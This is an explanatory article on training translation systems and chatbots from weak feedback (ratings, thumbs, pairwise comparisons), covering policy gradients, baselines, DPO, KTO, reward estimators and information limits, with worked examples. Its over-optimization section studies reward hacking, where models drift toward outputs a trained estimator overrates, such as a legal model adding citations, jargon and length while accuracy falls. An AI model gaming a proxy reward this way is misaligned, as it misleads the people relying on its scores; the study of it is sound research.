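# Training sequence models on ratings and pairwise preferences instead of reference answers

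## Reference answers, ratings and comparisons: what the learner is told

A sequence model, such as a translation system or a chatbot, is a machine-learning model that produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers usually train it on reference answers, which are correct outputs written by a person or another trusted source. They can also train it on judgments of its own outputs. For example, a reader might give a translation two stars out of five, prefer one chatbot reply to another, or copy a reply into an email, which implies it was good enough. These signals are called weak feedback because they give information about an output's quality without supplying a correct output.

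Developers usually train a model on reference answers until its output is passable, then use weak feedback to adapt it to a new subject, a new group of users or a standard that nobody has managed to write down.

### Full supervision, token by token

Given an input x, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the output. It then does the same for the second token, given the input and the first, and continues until it produces an end marker. The probability of a whole output y with T tokens is the product of these steps:

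p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

One system translated the English sentence "It was a thick forest" into German as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The fourth word is wrong, because "dick" describes a thick object such as a book, while a dense forest is "dicht". Suppose the model gave the five words probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). The probability of the whole sentence is their product, about 0.09. If "dichter" had a probability of only 0.1 in fourth place and nothing else changed, the better sentence would have a probability of about 0.03. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for a given input is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

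Full supervision raises the probability of each token of the reference answer. The standard objective is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model's parameters to increase the sum of log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁) over the tokens of the reference y* in every training pair. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, reserves the phrase "fully-supervised training" for this objective. The objective has a separate term for every position, so the learner receives the desired token at each step. Because the probabilities at each position add up to one, raising the desired token's probability lowers the combined probability of the other tokens.

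### The feedback protocol

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced the reference with a loop:

1. An input arrives.
2. The model draws an output at random from its policy, so probable outputs come up often and improbable ones now and then.
3. A user judges that output, in the simplest case with a single number.
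4. An update rule changes the parameters in the light of the judgment.
5. The next input arrives.

The learner never sees a correct answer or finds out what the user would have thought of a different output. The name "bandit feedback" comes from this second gap. A gambler playing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payout rates learns from each pull only what that machine pays. Online advertising has the same structure, since a site shows one advertisement and records whether the visitor clicked. Showing an untried advertisement may lose money today, but it is the only way to learn its click rate.

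In translation, every possible sentence is an arm of the bandit, so the number of arms is enormous. Sampling outputs from the policy keeps this manageable. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) explain in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* that a policy that spreads its probability widely explores, while a sharply peaked one keeps presenting the outputs to which it already gives the highest probability. They start from a model already trained with full supervision so that its samples are good enough to be worth a user's time.

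A variant of step 3 shows the user two outputs and asks which is better. Sokolov and colleagues considered this signal richer but twice as expensive, and doubted that users in a hurry would always provide it. They were addressing cases where full supervision is unavailable, and they warned readers not to expect gains over it.

### One translation under seven signals

The forest sentence comes from *Correct Me If You Can*, a study in which Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) paid ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, to work on machine translations of TED talks. The reference and the correction in the table are real. The other entries are examples of what a user might plausibly have sent about the same output, "Es war ein dicker Wald".

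| Signal | What a person does | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Translates the talk independently | "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" ("On the island was dense forest") |
| Correction | Edits the model's output | "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald" (roughly "What we had was a dense forest") |
| Marked errors | Highlights "dicker" | A right-or-wrong label for each word |
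| Five-star rating | Gives three stars | The number 3 |
| Thumbs up or down | Presses thumbs down | One of two values |
| Comparison | Prefers "Es war ein dichter Wald" | Two outputs and which of them won |
| Click | Copies the text, or doesn't | A record of the action or its absence |

The feedback in the upper rows has flaws. The reference mentions an island that is not in the English sentence, because its translator knew the rest of the talk. Full supervision will still push the model towards "Auf der Insel". The correction fixes "dicker" but also changes a verb that was fine, which Kreutzer and colleagues call over-editing. Their participants left 26% of sentences untouched when asked to mark errors and 0.3% when asked to correct them. However, annotators who only mark errors cannot highlight a missing word or show where a misplaced word belongs.

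Training uses the same token-level objective for a correction as for a reference answer. From the third row down, the feedback is weak. The three-star rating doesn't show which word lost the translation its other two stars. In the comparison, the winning sentence happens to be a faultless translation, but the learner cannot tell, because a choice between two bad translations would have taken the same form.

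### Deliberate verdicts, inferred verdicts and automatic checks

Users give explicit feedback, such as stars, thumbs and comparisons, deliberately. Developers infer implicit feedback from things users do for other reasons. Kreutzer worked with both kinds on the shopping site eBay, where users rated translated product titles with stars and their behaviour in cross-language searches provided implicit feedback.

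Users give implicit feedback without any effort, but its meaning is often unclear. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user may be satisfied with a chatbot's answer and still not copy it, so the absence of a click does not mean the user disliked the answer. Whether users copy an answer also depends on its type, since they are more likely to copy code than advice about a quarrel, whatever the quality of either. Later messages are also hard to interpret. *UPSHIFT* (2026), a method for fitting a chatbot to one user, assumes that people who intervene after a reply are on average trying to get a more satisfying one. But a particular follow-up may simply take the task to its next stage, or the user may have changed their mind about the goal.

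In the loop described above, the model changes after each judgment, which is called online learning. Companies find it easier to log outputs and judgments and train on them later. According to Kreutzer, a translation system in public use can easily gather only logged feedback, because online learning needs both the feedback and the update in real time. The logged outputs may come from an older model or a different one. Training on them is then called off-policy learning, while on-policy learning uses the current model's own outputs. Off-policy learning raises the counterfactual question of what feedback the new model would have received in the old one's place, which is harder to answer the more the two models differ.

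The judge in step 3 can be a program, such as a unit test, which runs a piece of code and checks the result. The model writes a function and the test returns pass or fail, without ever showing the model a correct function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats training on such checks in mathematics and code as a separate method, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". He describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of wishes that are hard to quantify. Tests can be more consistent than people, who tire and disagree, but no test can establish whether a letter of condolence has the right tone. Success with unit tests is therefore poor evidence that star ratings will work, even with the same training algorithm.

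### Why anyone wants weak feedback

Reference translations have to be written by professionals or skilled bilinguals. Most users of a translation system are neither, but Kreutzer observes that they may still be able to say whether the output makes sense, point out a glaring mistake or report whether the translation got them what they wanted. When she wrote, Facebook and eBay already had star-rating buttons under their translations, though outsiders could not tell whether either company trained on the ratings. Simpler feedback is also faster to give. In the TED study, correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and 42 more clicks and keystrokes.

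For some tasks expertise would not help, because people can recognise a good result far more easily than they can produce one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Hardly anyone could control its joints manually to perform one, but non-experts can compare two short clips and pick the one that looks more like a backflip.

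Another reason to use weak feedback is that full supervision gives the model no practice at continuing from its own output. During maximum-likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the reference, but in use it has only the tokens it has generated, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Weak feedback is given on the model's own outputs, so it addresses the errors the model actually makes. It can also be collected wherever people use the system, which may be on text very different from the parliamentary debates and news that fill the large collections of reference translations.

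### BLEU and its limits

The early experiments report their results in BLEU, a score that Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. It measures how many of a translation's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in a reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of those four proportions, with a penalty for translations that are too short, on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures overlap, and overlap can miss the point. "Es war ein dichter Wald" shares no run of four words with "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald", so the bare formula gives this good translation zero, the same as the version with the wrong adjective. (Researchers who score single sentences replace such zero counts with small numbers.)

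These accidents partly average out over a whole test set. But *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that much of BLEU's apparent agreement with human judges came from a few very bad systems that would score badly on any metric. For English to Kazakh, leaving out two such systems lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. When systems are similar in quality, human judges may not see an improvement even if the gain in BLEU is statistically significant. Even so, 74.3% of the papers surveyed in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) used only BLEU.

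Newer metrics built on neural networks consistently beat BLEU in the 2022 round of the main annual comparison, according to *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements* (2024), but they cover far fewer languages. The 2025 results were less clear. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) measured how well each metric reproduced human verdicts on which of two systems was better. BLEU scored 0.770, ahead of the neural metric COMET-22 at 0.709 and behind the language model GPT-4.1, used as a judge, at 0.849. They suspect that harder texts and a wider range of languages contributed to this result, but have no settled explanation. BLEU is therefore usable for detecting large differences, but a gain of a point or so deserves little weight unless human judges confirm it.

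### From translation to chatbots

Learning from human scores is older than either application. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had people watch a program play Tetris and send it positive or negative signals. In 2015 Sokolov and colleagues applied bandit feedback to statistical translation systems. Their learner re-ranked candidate translations from an existing system, and its feedback came from a simulated user that computed BLEU against a reference hidden from the learner. In 2017 Kreutzer and colleagues adapted this method, and an existing version that learned from comparisons, from statistical systems to neural networks. They reported gains of up to 5.89 BLEU points, again with simulated feedback.

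A parallel line of research began outside language. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. Having people score every action would have taken far too many hours, so they trained a second model, called a reward estimator or reward model, to predict the contractors' choices and used it to supply the rewards. People then had to judge less than 1% of the learner's interactions.

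Researchers applied the approach to language models from 2019 onwards, first to tasks such as summarization. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard recipe in 2022. In Lambert's account it has three stages: full supervision on roughly 10,000 examples, training a reward estimator on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning against that estimator on 31,000 prompts. ChatGPT followed the same method with small changes in data collection. The last stage resembles the loop from translation, and Lambert calls its reward "bandit-style" because each prompt gets one complete response and one score. In the translation protocol a user judges every output, whereas in the chatbot recipe people judge a sample in advance and the reward estimator scores the outputs during training. Direct preference optimization, published in May 2023, removes the estimator and updates the model from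 the comparisons themselves.

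## How one rating or one comparison changes a model

A rating is a single number, and a sequence model can have billions of parameters. Training has to use that number to change all of them slightly, without any record of how other outputs would have scored. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how the main methods do this and where they differ.

Suppose that for some input the model can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A user would score them 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, but scores only the output that the model produces. The model produces A most often, although B would score highest. Its average score is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.53.

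The probabilities come from three raw scores called logits, one per output. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so raising one output's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. In a real model, the logits belong to single tokens and depend on parameters that all inputs share.

### The expected score and its one-sample gradient

Let r(y) be the score a user would give output y. The goal is to raise the expected score, averaged over inputs:

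J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y)

The 2017 translation experiments by Kreutzer and colleagues minimise an expected loss, which is the same objective with the sign reversed. The gradient of J is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Written out, it is the sum of r(y) × ∇p(y | x) over all outputs, and computing it would take a score for every one of them. But ∇p equals p × ∇log p, which turns the sum into an average over the model's own outputs:

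∇J = Σ p(y | x) × r(y) × ∇log p(y | x) = E[ r(y) × ∇log p(y | x) ]

A single sample gives a rough estimate of an average, so after each judgment the learner moves the parameters by r(y) × ∇log p(y | x) times a small step size called the learning rate. Ronald Williams published this rule in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and methods built on it are called policy gradient methods. The rule doesn't require a formula for the score, so the score can be a user's star rating.

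With a softmax, the gradient of log p with respect to the drawn output's logit is one minus that output's probability. For every other logit, it is minus the probability of the corresponding output. If the model draws A, the gradient is (0.4, −0.3, −0.1). Multiplying this by A's score of 0.4 gives an update of (0.16, −0.12, −0.04).

Full supervision with B as the reference answer would give the update (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), which is also the REINFORCE update for B with a perfect score of 1. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use, training on the reference raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.59. Training on the rating of A lowers B's probability to 0.25, because any positive score, even a mediocre one, raises the probability of the output that received it.

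The table lists every update that could have happened.

| Output drawn | Chance | Score | Update to (A, B, C) | Update with a baseline of 0.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | (0.16, −0.12, −0.04) | (−0.052, 0.039, 0.013) |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | (−0.54, 0.63, −0.09) | (−0.222, 0.259, −0.037) |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.06, 0.18) | (0.198, 0.099, −0.297) |
| Average | | 0.53 | (−0.078, 0.111, −0.033) | (−0.078, 0.111, −0.033) |

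The average in the bottom row is exactly the gradient of J, and it raises B and lowers the other two. Each single update is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient. It can point the wrong way, but the errors average out over many draws. This holds only if the current model drew the outputs, so outputs logged from an older model need different estimators.

### Noise and the average-reward baseline

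Without a baseline, seven updates in ten raise A or C. The learner makes progress only because the occasional draws of B cause bigger changes. The average squared distance between a single update and the true gradient, one measure of the noise, is 0.22, about eleven times the squared length of the gradient.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b, usually the running mean of past scores, from each score, so the update becomes (r(y) − b) × ∇log p(y | x). With a baseline of 0.53, drawing A produces the update (−0.052, 0.039, 0.013), which lowers A's probability because A scored below average. The noise falls from 0.22 to 0.03. Subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average update, because ∇log p averages to zero over the model's own outputs (probabilities always add up to one, so they cannot all rise).

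The new update also raises the probability of C, the worst output. A low score for A doesn't show which alternative is better, so B and C gain in proportion to the probabilities they already have. Even so, the baseline improved results in the translation experiments by about one BLEU point.

A running mean averages scores over all inputs, easy and hard. If the best available translation of a difficult sentence scores 0.45 and the baseline is 0.53, the update makes that translation less likely. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) avoid this by drawing several outputs for the same prompt and using the mean score of the others as each output's baseline. Suppose the model draws A and B, and B scores 0.5 higher than A. The averaged update is then (−0.25, 0.25, 0). Two ratings for the same input thus work like a comparison that also records the size of the difference.

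Ahmadian and colleagues mainly questioned proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard algorithm for training chatbots on feedback. PPO adds a "critic", a network that predicts the final score from a partial output, and a clipping rule that limits how far one update can go. Both were designed for learners that start from almost nothing and whose updates can be unstable, but a pretrained language model already puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss, and that plain policy gradients beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate on dialogue and summarization data. Those scores came from a reward estimator that could judge any number of outputs, whereas a live user will seldom rate four versions of the same reply.

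### Drawing pairs for a user to compare

A comparison doesn't give either output a score, so Kreutzer and colleagues kept the policy gradient but applied it to pairs of translations. The objective is to make correctly ordered pairs more probable. The feedback on each pair is one or zero, or in simulations, the difference between two scores.

Two outputs sampled from the model as usual would often be identical, 46% of the time in the example. The method therefore flips the sign of every logit before sampling the second output, which reverses the model's ranking. In the example, the reversed distribution gives A a probability of 0.11, B 0.22 and C 0.67.

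With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the reversed distribution nearly always picks an absurd word. Whole sentences drawn from it were neither fluent nor related to the source. The published algorithm instead chooses one position at random, draws that word from the reversed distribution, and draws the rest from the ordinary one. At each position it conditions on the model's most probable words so far, rather than on the words it has drawn. The user then sees an ordinary translation next to a slightly worse one.

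The update adds two gradients, one that raises the first output's logits and one that lowers the second's. Under certain assumptions, errors in the two gradients tend to offset each other, so their sum is less noisy than an update from a single rating. However, many comparisons are uninformative. If the three outputs were single words, the model would pair A with C 40% of the time and B with A, the comparison that matters most, about 3% of the time.

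### Bradley–Terry and direct preference optimization

Most later work on comparisons starts from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score and that the chance of winning depends on the difference:

P(B beats A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If output A scores 0.4 and output B scores 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that B will win 62% of comparisons. If B actually won 90%, the fitted gap between their scores would be 2.2. Only the gap affects the prediction, so adding ten points to the score of every output for the same input changes nothing. The model also assumes that all raters share one scale, so it treats differences in what they want as mistakes.

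Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this formula to train the policy itself. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with an objective that rewards high scores and charges for moving away from the starting model, which they call the reference policy p_ref:

maximise E[ r(y) ] − β × KL(p, p_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) over the outputs of the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily. The exact solution to this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(r(y) / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. For the example with β = 0.5, the solution is 0.40 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.05 for C.

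The derivation then runs backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, the scores follow from the best policy:

r(y) = β × log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ) + a term that is the same for every y

The common term would be very expensive to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, where only differences matter. The result is a loss that involves nothing but the probabilities of the winner w and the loser l under the two models:

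loss = −log σ( β × log(p(w) / p_ref(w)) − β × log(p(l) / p_ref(l)) )

At the first step the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ is one half. For "B beats A", the update to the logits is (β / 2) × (−1, 1, 0), or (−0.05, 0.05, 0) with β = 0.1. It points in the same direction as the earlier update from two ratings. C's logit does not change because nobody judged C. Later steps on the same pair shrink as the gap between winner and loser widens. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

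The loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so in a large model whose outputs share parameters, the probabilities of both can fall, as long as the rejected output's falls faster. A technical review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), lists this among DPO's known failures as "likelihood displacement".

### Thumbs up or down without a pair

Users who press a thumbs-up button have usually seen one reply, so their verdicts do not come in pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) works with such data. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Let h(y) be log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)), the amount by which training has raised or lowered an output. The loss is:

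- for a thumbs up, λ_up × (1 − σ(β × (h(y) − z)))
- for a thumbs down, λ_down × (1 − σ(β × (z − h(y))))

The reference point z estimates how far the whole model has drifted. Computing it properly would require fresh samples, so the method pairs each input in a training batch with an output from a different input and averages h over those mismatched pairs. The two λ weights compensate for an imbalance between thumbs up and thumbs down. With ten thumbs down for every thumbs up, the recommended setting counts each thumbs up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs down.

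At the first step, a thumbs up on B gives (β / 4) × (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and a thumbs down on A gives (β / 4) × (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). Their sum is a multiple of (−1, 1, 0), the direction of DPO's first step. But the two ratings can come from different people, and a user can reject both A and C, which they cannot do in a comparison.

KTO also differs in that an output's influence on the update fades towards zero when its h is already very high or very low. This protects the model from mislabelled data, because a good reply with an accidental thumbs down soon has almost no effect on training. It may also keep the model from learning from examples that are hard but correct.

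DPO and KTO also differ when raters disagree. Suppose 60% prefer B to A and 40% prefer A. With β = 1, DPO's ideal solution still produces A more often than B, by four to three, because the starting model favoured A by two to one and the majority for B is too small to outweigh that. With β = 0.1, it produces B much more often than A. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that KTO's update favours the majority's choice in such cases when it weighs favourable and unfavourable ratings equally.

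KTO matched or beat DPO in experiments on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers kept a single output per prompt, which removed all pairing and 72% of the data. The resulting model won 63.1% of contests against the dataset's own answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error were about 3.6 points each, so the result is better evidence that KTO matches DPO than that it beats it. GPT-4 judged the contests. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were artificial, since the researchers made them by splitting existing comparisons into a "good" and a "bad" half, whereas real ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

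### Training a second model to supply the scores

Christiano and colleagues used a reward estimator to get more training signal from a small number of human judgments. The same method, training the estimator first and then the policy, works for translation.

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) trained estimators on both kinds of feedback. For five-point ratings, they standardised each rater's scores, because some people rarely give a five, then averaged across raters and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1. They then used regression to minimise the squared difference between the estimator's prediction and that number. For comparisons, they fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, adjusting the estimator until its score differences matched how often each translation had won.

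The researchers had judgments on only 800 translations, so they added 90,000 translations from other subjects, with automatically computed scores, to prevent overfitting. In the second stage, they sampled five translations per sentence from the policy, scored all five with the estimator, and updated the policy with a policy gradient computed from those scores.

This route has two advantages. The estimator generalises, so one judgment of "dicker Wald" can affect the scores of many similar sentences that no one has judged. It can also score the current model's outputs at every step, while DPO and KTO in their basic form keep reusing a fixed set of old ones. But the estimator also introduces a new source of error, because policy gradients push the model towards whatever scores highest, including outputs the estimator overrates. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler deliberately sampled less varied outputs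 than usual from their policy, to keep them close to the kind of text the estimator was trained on.

### Over-optimization and the drift penalty

Suppose an estimator scores A and B correctly but has seen few examples of C and gives it 1.0 instead of 0.2. Perhaps C is long and confident, and such answers did well in the data. The table shows the best policy under the estimator for different values of the penalty β.

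| β | Drift (KL) | Probability of C | Estimated mean score | True mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| 0.05 | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| No penalty | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The true score rises at first because probability moves from A to both B and C. Then B stops gaining probability, C comes to hold most of it, and the true score falls below its starting value while the estimated score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization, the form of reward hacking that occurs when the measured score comes from a trained estimator.

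In practice, the training program subtracts the penalty from each output's score, giving r(y) − β × log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)). If training has doubled B's probability and β is 0.1, B's score falls from 0.9 to about 0.83. An output that the starting model hardly ever produced needs a much higher score to become common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" estimator with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller estimators of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against the smaller estimators. The gold score rose and fell as in the table. For reinforcement learning, it followed d × (a − b × log d), where d is the square root of the drift, and a and b are constants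 fitted to each setting. Larger estimators and more comparisons delayed the fall, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the estimators did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this finding may depend on their settings. The study is also limited because its gold judge was a language model, with none of the inconsistency of real raters.

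In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how much drift a set of comparisons can support. They prove, for a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the drift or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The number of comparisons limits the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M outputs, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit by only about 40%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. It implies that developers should let the allowed drift grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

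An estimator's errors do harm when they favour the outputs towards which training is heading. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if the estimator overrated A, B and C by the same amount, optimization would do no harm because their ranking would stay the same.

A model can get worse even when its drift is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal-reasoning model against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy reward rose, although the logged drift was still below 0.01. By the end of training, the model's answers had more citations, more legal jargon and 86 more words on average, and accuracy on a larger test had dropped by 43 percentage points. The penalty limits how far a bad score can move the model, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement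 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that it does not correct the score.

DPO has no separate estimator to exploit, yet it over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the win rates of DPO-type models, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula that Gao and colleagues had found. Whether the comparisons train a separate estimator or the model itself, they provide little information about outputs far from those that people judged. Collecting new judgments of the updated model's outputs addresses this directly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the estimator on updated feedback slows over-optimization, though each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

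### Which methods developers use in 2025 and 2026

Modern recipes combine several of these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical sequence as full supervision, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and names group relative policy optimization (GRPO) as a widely used algorithm for the last stage. GRPO drops PPO's critic and compares each output with others drawn for the same prompt, much like the leave-one-out baseline. Current chatbots are therefore still trained with the policy gradient of 1992, often with automatic checks in place of human scores.

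DPO is also available commercially. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO service to train GPT-4.1 mini on 438 preference pairs. KTO is less widely used, but *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extended it to diffusion language models, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extended it to code. DPO and reward estimators have largely replaced the pairwise objective of 2017.

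The drift penalty is no longer universal. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites two large efforts to train models for reasoning, both of which omitted the penalty and at least one of which took its rewards from fixed rules. A rule that checks an answer is harder for a model to exploit than a trained estimator. The penalty still matters with trained estimators, and Ahmadian and colleagues report that a model's text loses coherence without it.

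### One score for every token

All these methods have difficulty determining which tokens earned the reward, a problem called "credit assignment" that the three-output example does not show. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the policy gradient multiplies every token's gradient by the same score.

The five words of "Es war ein dicker Wald" had probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. If the sentence's rating is 0.1 below the baseline, the logits of those words fall by 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.07 and 0.01, even though four of the words are correct. The logit of the faulty "dicker" falls furthest, but only because the model gave that word the lowest probability. If its probability had been 0.95, its logit would have fallen least, so mistakes the model is confident in are the hardest to correct with a single rating.

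With many ratings, training eventually separates the words that lower a score from the words that appear alongside them. Sentences with "dicker Wald" score lower on average than sentences with "dichter Wald", while "Wald" occurs in both, so the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel. Longer outputs need more ratings because each score covers more decisions.

A well-chosen comparison can correct an error faster. If "Es war ein dichter Wald" beats "Es war ein dicker Wald", the first three words have the same probabilities in both sentences and cancel exactly in DPO's loss, so the loss depends only on the words from the error onwards. When two chatbot replies differ from the opening sentence onwards, the comparison doesn't isolate a mistake in this way, and the update raises the probability of everything in the winner, including its errors.

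Other methods use more detailed feedback. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds a right-or-wrong verdict on each step of a mathematical solution to the verdict on the final answer. A user's next message may also identify the faulty word. PPO uses a critic to estimate each token's credit without extra feedback, by predicting the final score after every token. Ahmadian and colleagues found that training worked at least as well when they treated the whole reply as one action, so the critic's per-token predictions were not worth the added complexity in their setting.

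## What theory says is lost without reference answers

When a learner gets a single score for a whole sentence, it has to infer which words affected the score. Information theory gives a rough measure of how much less information the learner gets from a score than from a reference answer.

### Counting the bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A signal that takes the value v with probability P(v) carries, on average, at most

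H = −Σ P(v) × log₂ P(v)

bits, a quantity known as its entropy. When raters make errors, the part of the entropy that comes from those errors is worthless and has to be subtracted. Take a rater who picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time. The choice has an entropy of 1 bit, the errors account for 0.81 of it, and 0.19 is left.

A reference answer specifies one token from the whole vocabulary at every position. For a learner that finds every string of tokens equally likely, with a vocabulary of 30,000, the reference carries log₂ 30,000 = 14.9 bits per token, or about 297 bits for 20 tokens. A trained model finds some strings more likely than others, and a reference to which it already gives probability p(y | x) carries −log₂ p(y | x) bits. The translation model in the earlier example gave "Es war ein dichter Wald" a probability of 0.03, so that sentence would carry about 5 bits as a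 reference. Full supervision minimises the sum of these bits over the training data, so references carry fewer bits as the model improves.

| Signal | Assumption | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, 20 tokens | All strings equally likely | 297 |
| Reference, 5 tokens | Model already gives it a probability of 0.03 | 5.0 |
| Five-star rating | All five values equally common | 2.3 |
| Thumbs up or down | Both equally common | 1 |
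| Thumbs up or down | 90% are thumbs up | 0.47 |
| Comparison | Rater is right 75% of the time | 0.19 |
| Optional reaction | Users leave one on 0.1% of messages | 0.011 per message |

Matching the 297-bit reference would take nearly 1,600 such comparisons, but matching the 5-bit one would take only 27. A large volume of feedback can also make up for weak signals. A service that handles a million messages a day would collect up to 11,000 bits daily from its rare reactions, as much as 2,300 references of 5 bits each. All the bit counts for weak feedback are upper limits, since a star rating also depends on the rater's mood and on accidental clicks.

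The gap widens as outputs get longer. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a success-or-failure reward at the end of a task provides a fixed number of bits regardless of the task's length, while grading every token provides more bits as the length grows. In its method, the model writes a short analysis of an earlier attempt, and the model's own token probabilities given that analysis are used to grade each token of a new attempt. These grades make the outcome easier to learn from, but they cannot contain more information about the task than the outcome and the model's existing knowledge.

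### Learning to reason with 13 parameters

A bit count treats all bits as equally valuable, but most of the bits in a reference may be irrelevant to the task. A worked solution to a maths problem also records its writer's vocabulary, layout and order of steps, which full supervision trains the model to reproduce. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that rewards separate the relevant part from the rest. Pass-or-fail rewards for k attempts at a problem carry at most k bits. But the features that make an attempt correct correlate with the reward, so their effect adds up over many fresh attempts, while the effect of uncorrelated features such as wording cancels out.

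If they are right, a model with very little room to change should learn more from rewards than from references. Morris and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters. They froze those parameters and trained a handful of new ones, using fixed random matrices to spread them across the model's layers. They trained on the 7,500 school-level word problems in the GSM8K dataset, and a program gave the reward by checking whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one.

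With 13 trainable numbers, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% when training used rewards and to 83% when it used reference answers. With 120 numbers, it reached 95% and 84%. Training on reference answers needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. The 13 numbers take up 208 bits, whereas the training run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits of reward (four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data). The model evidently needed to store very little of the reward information it received.

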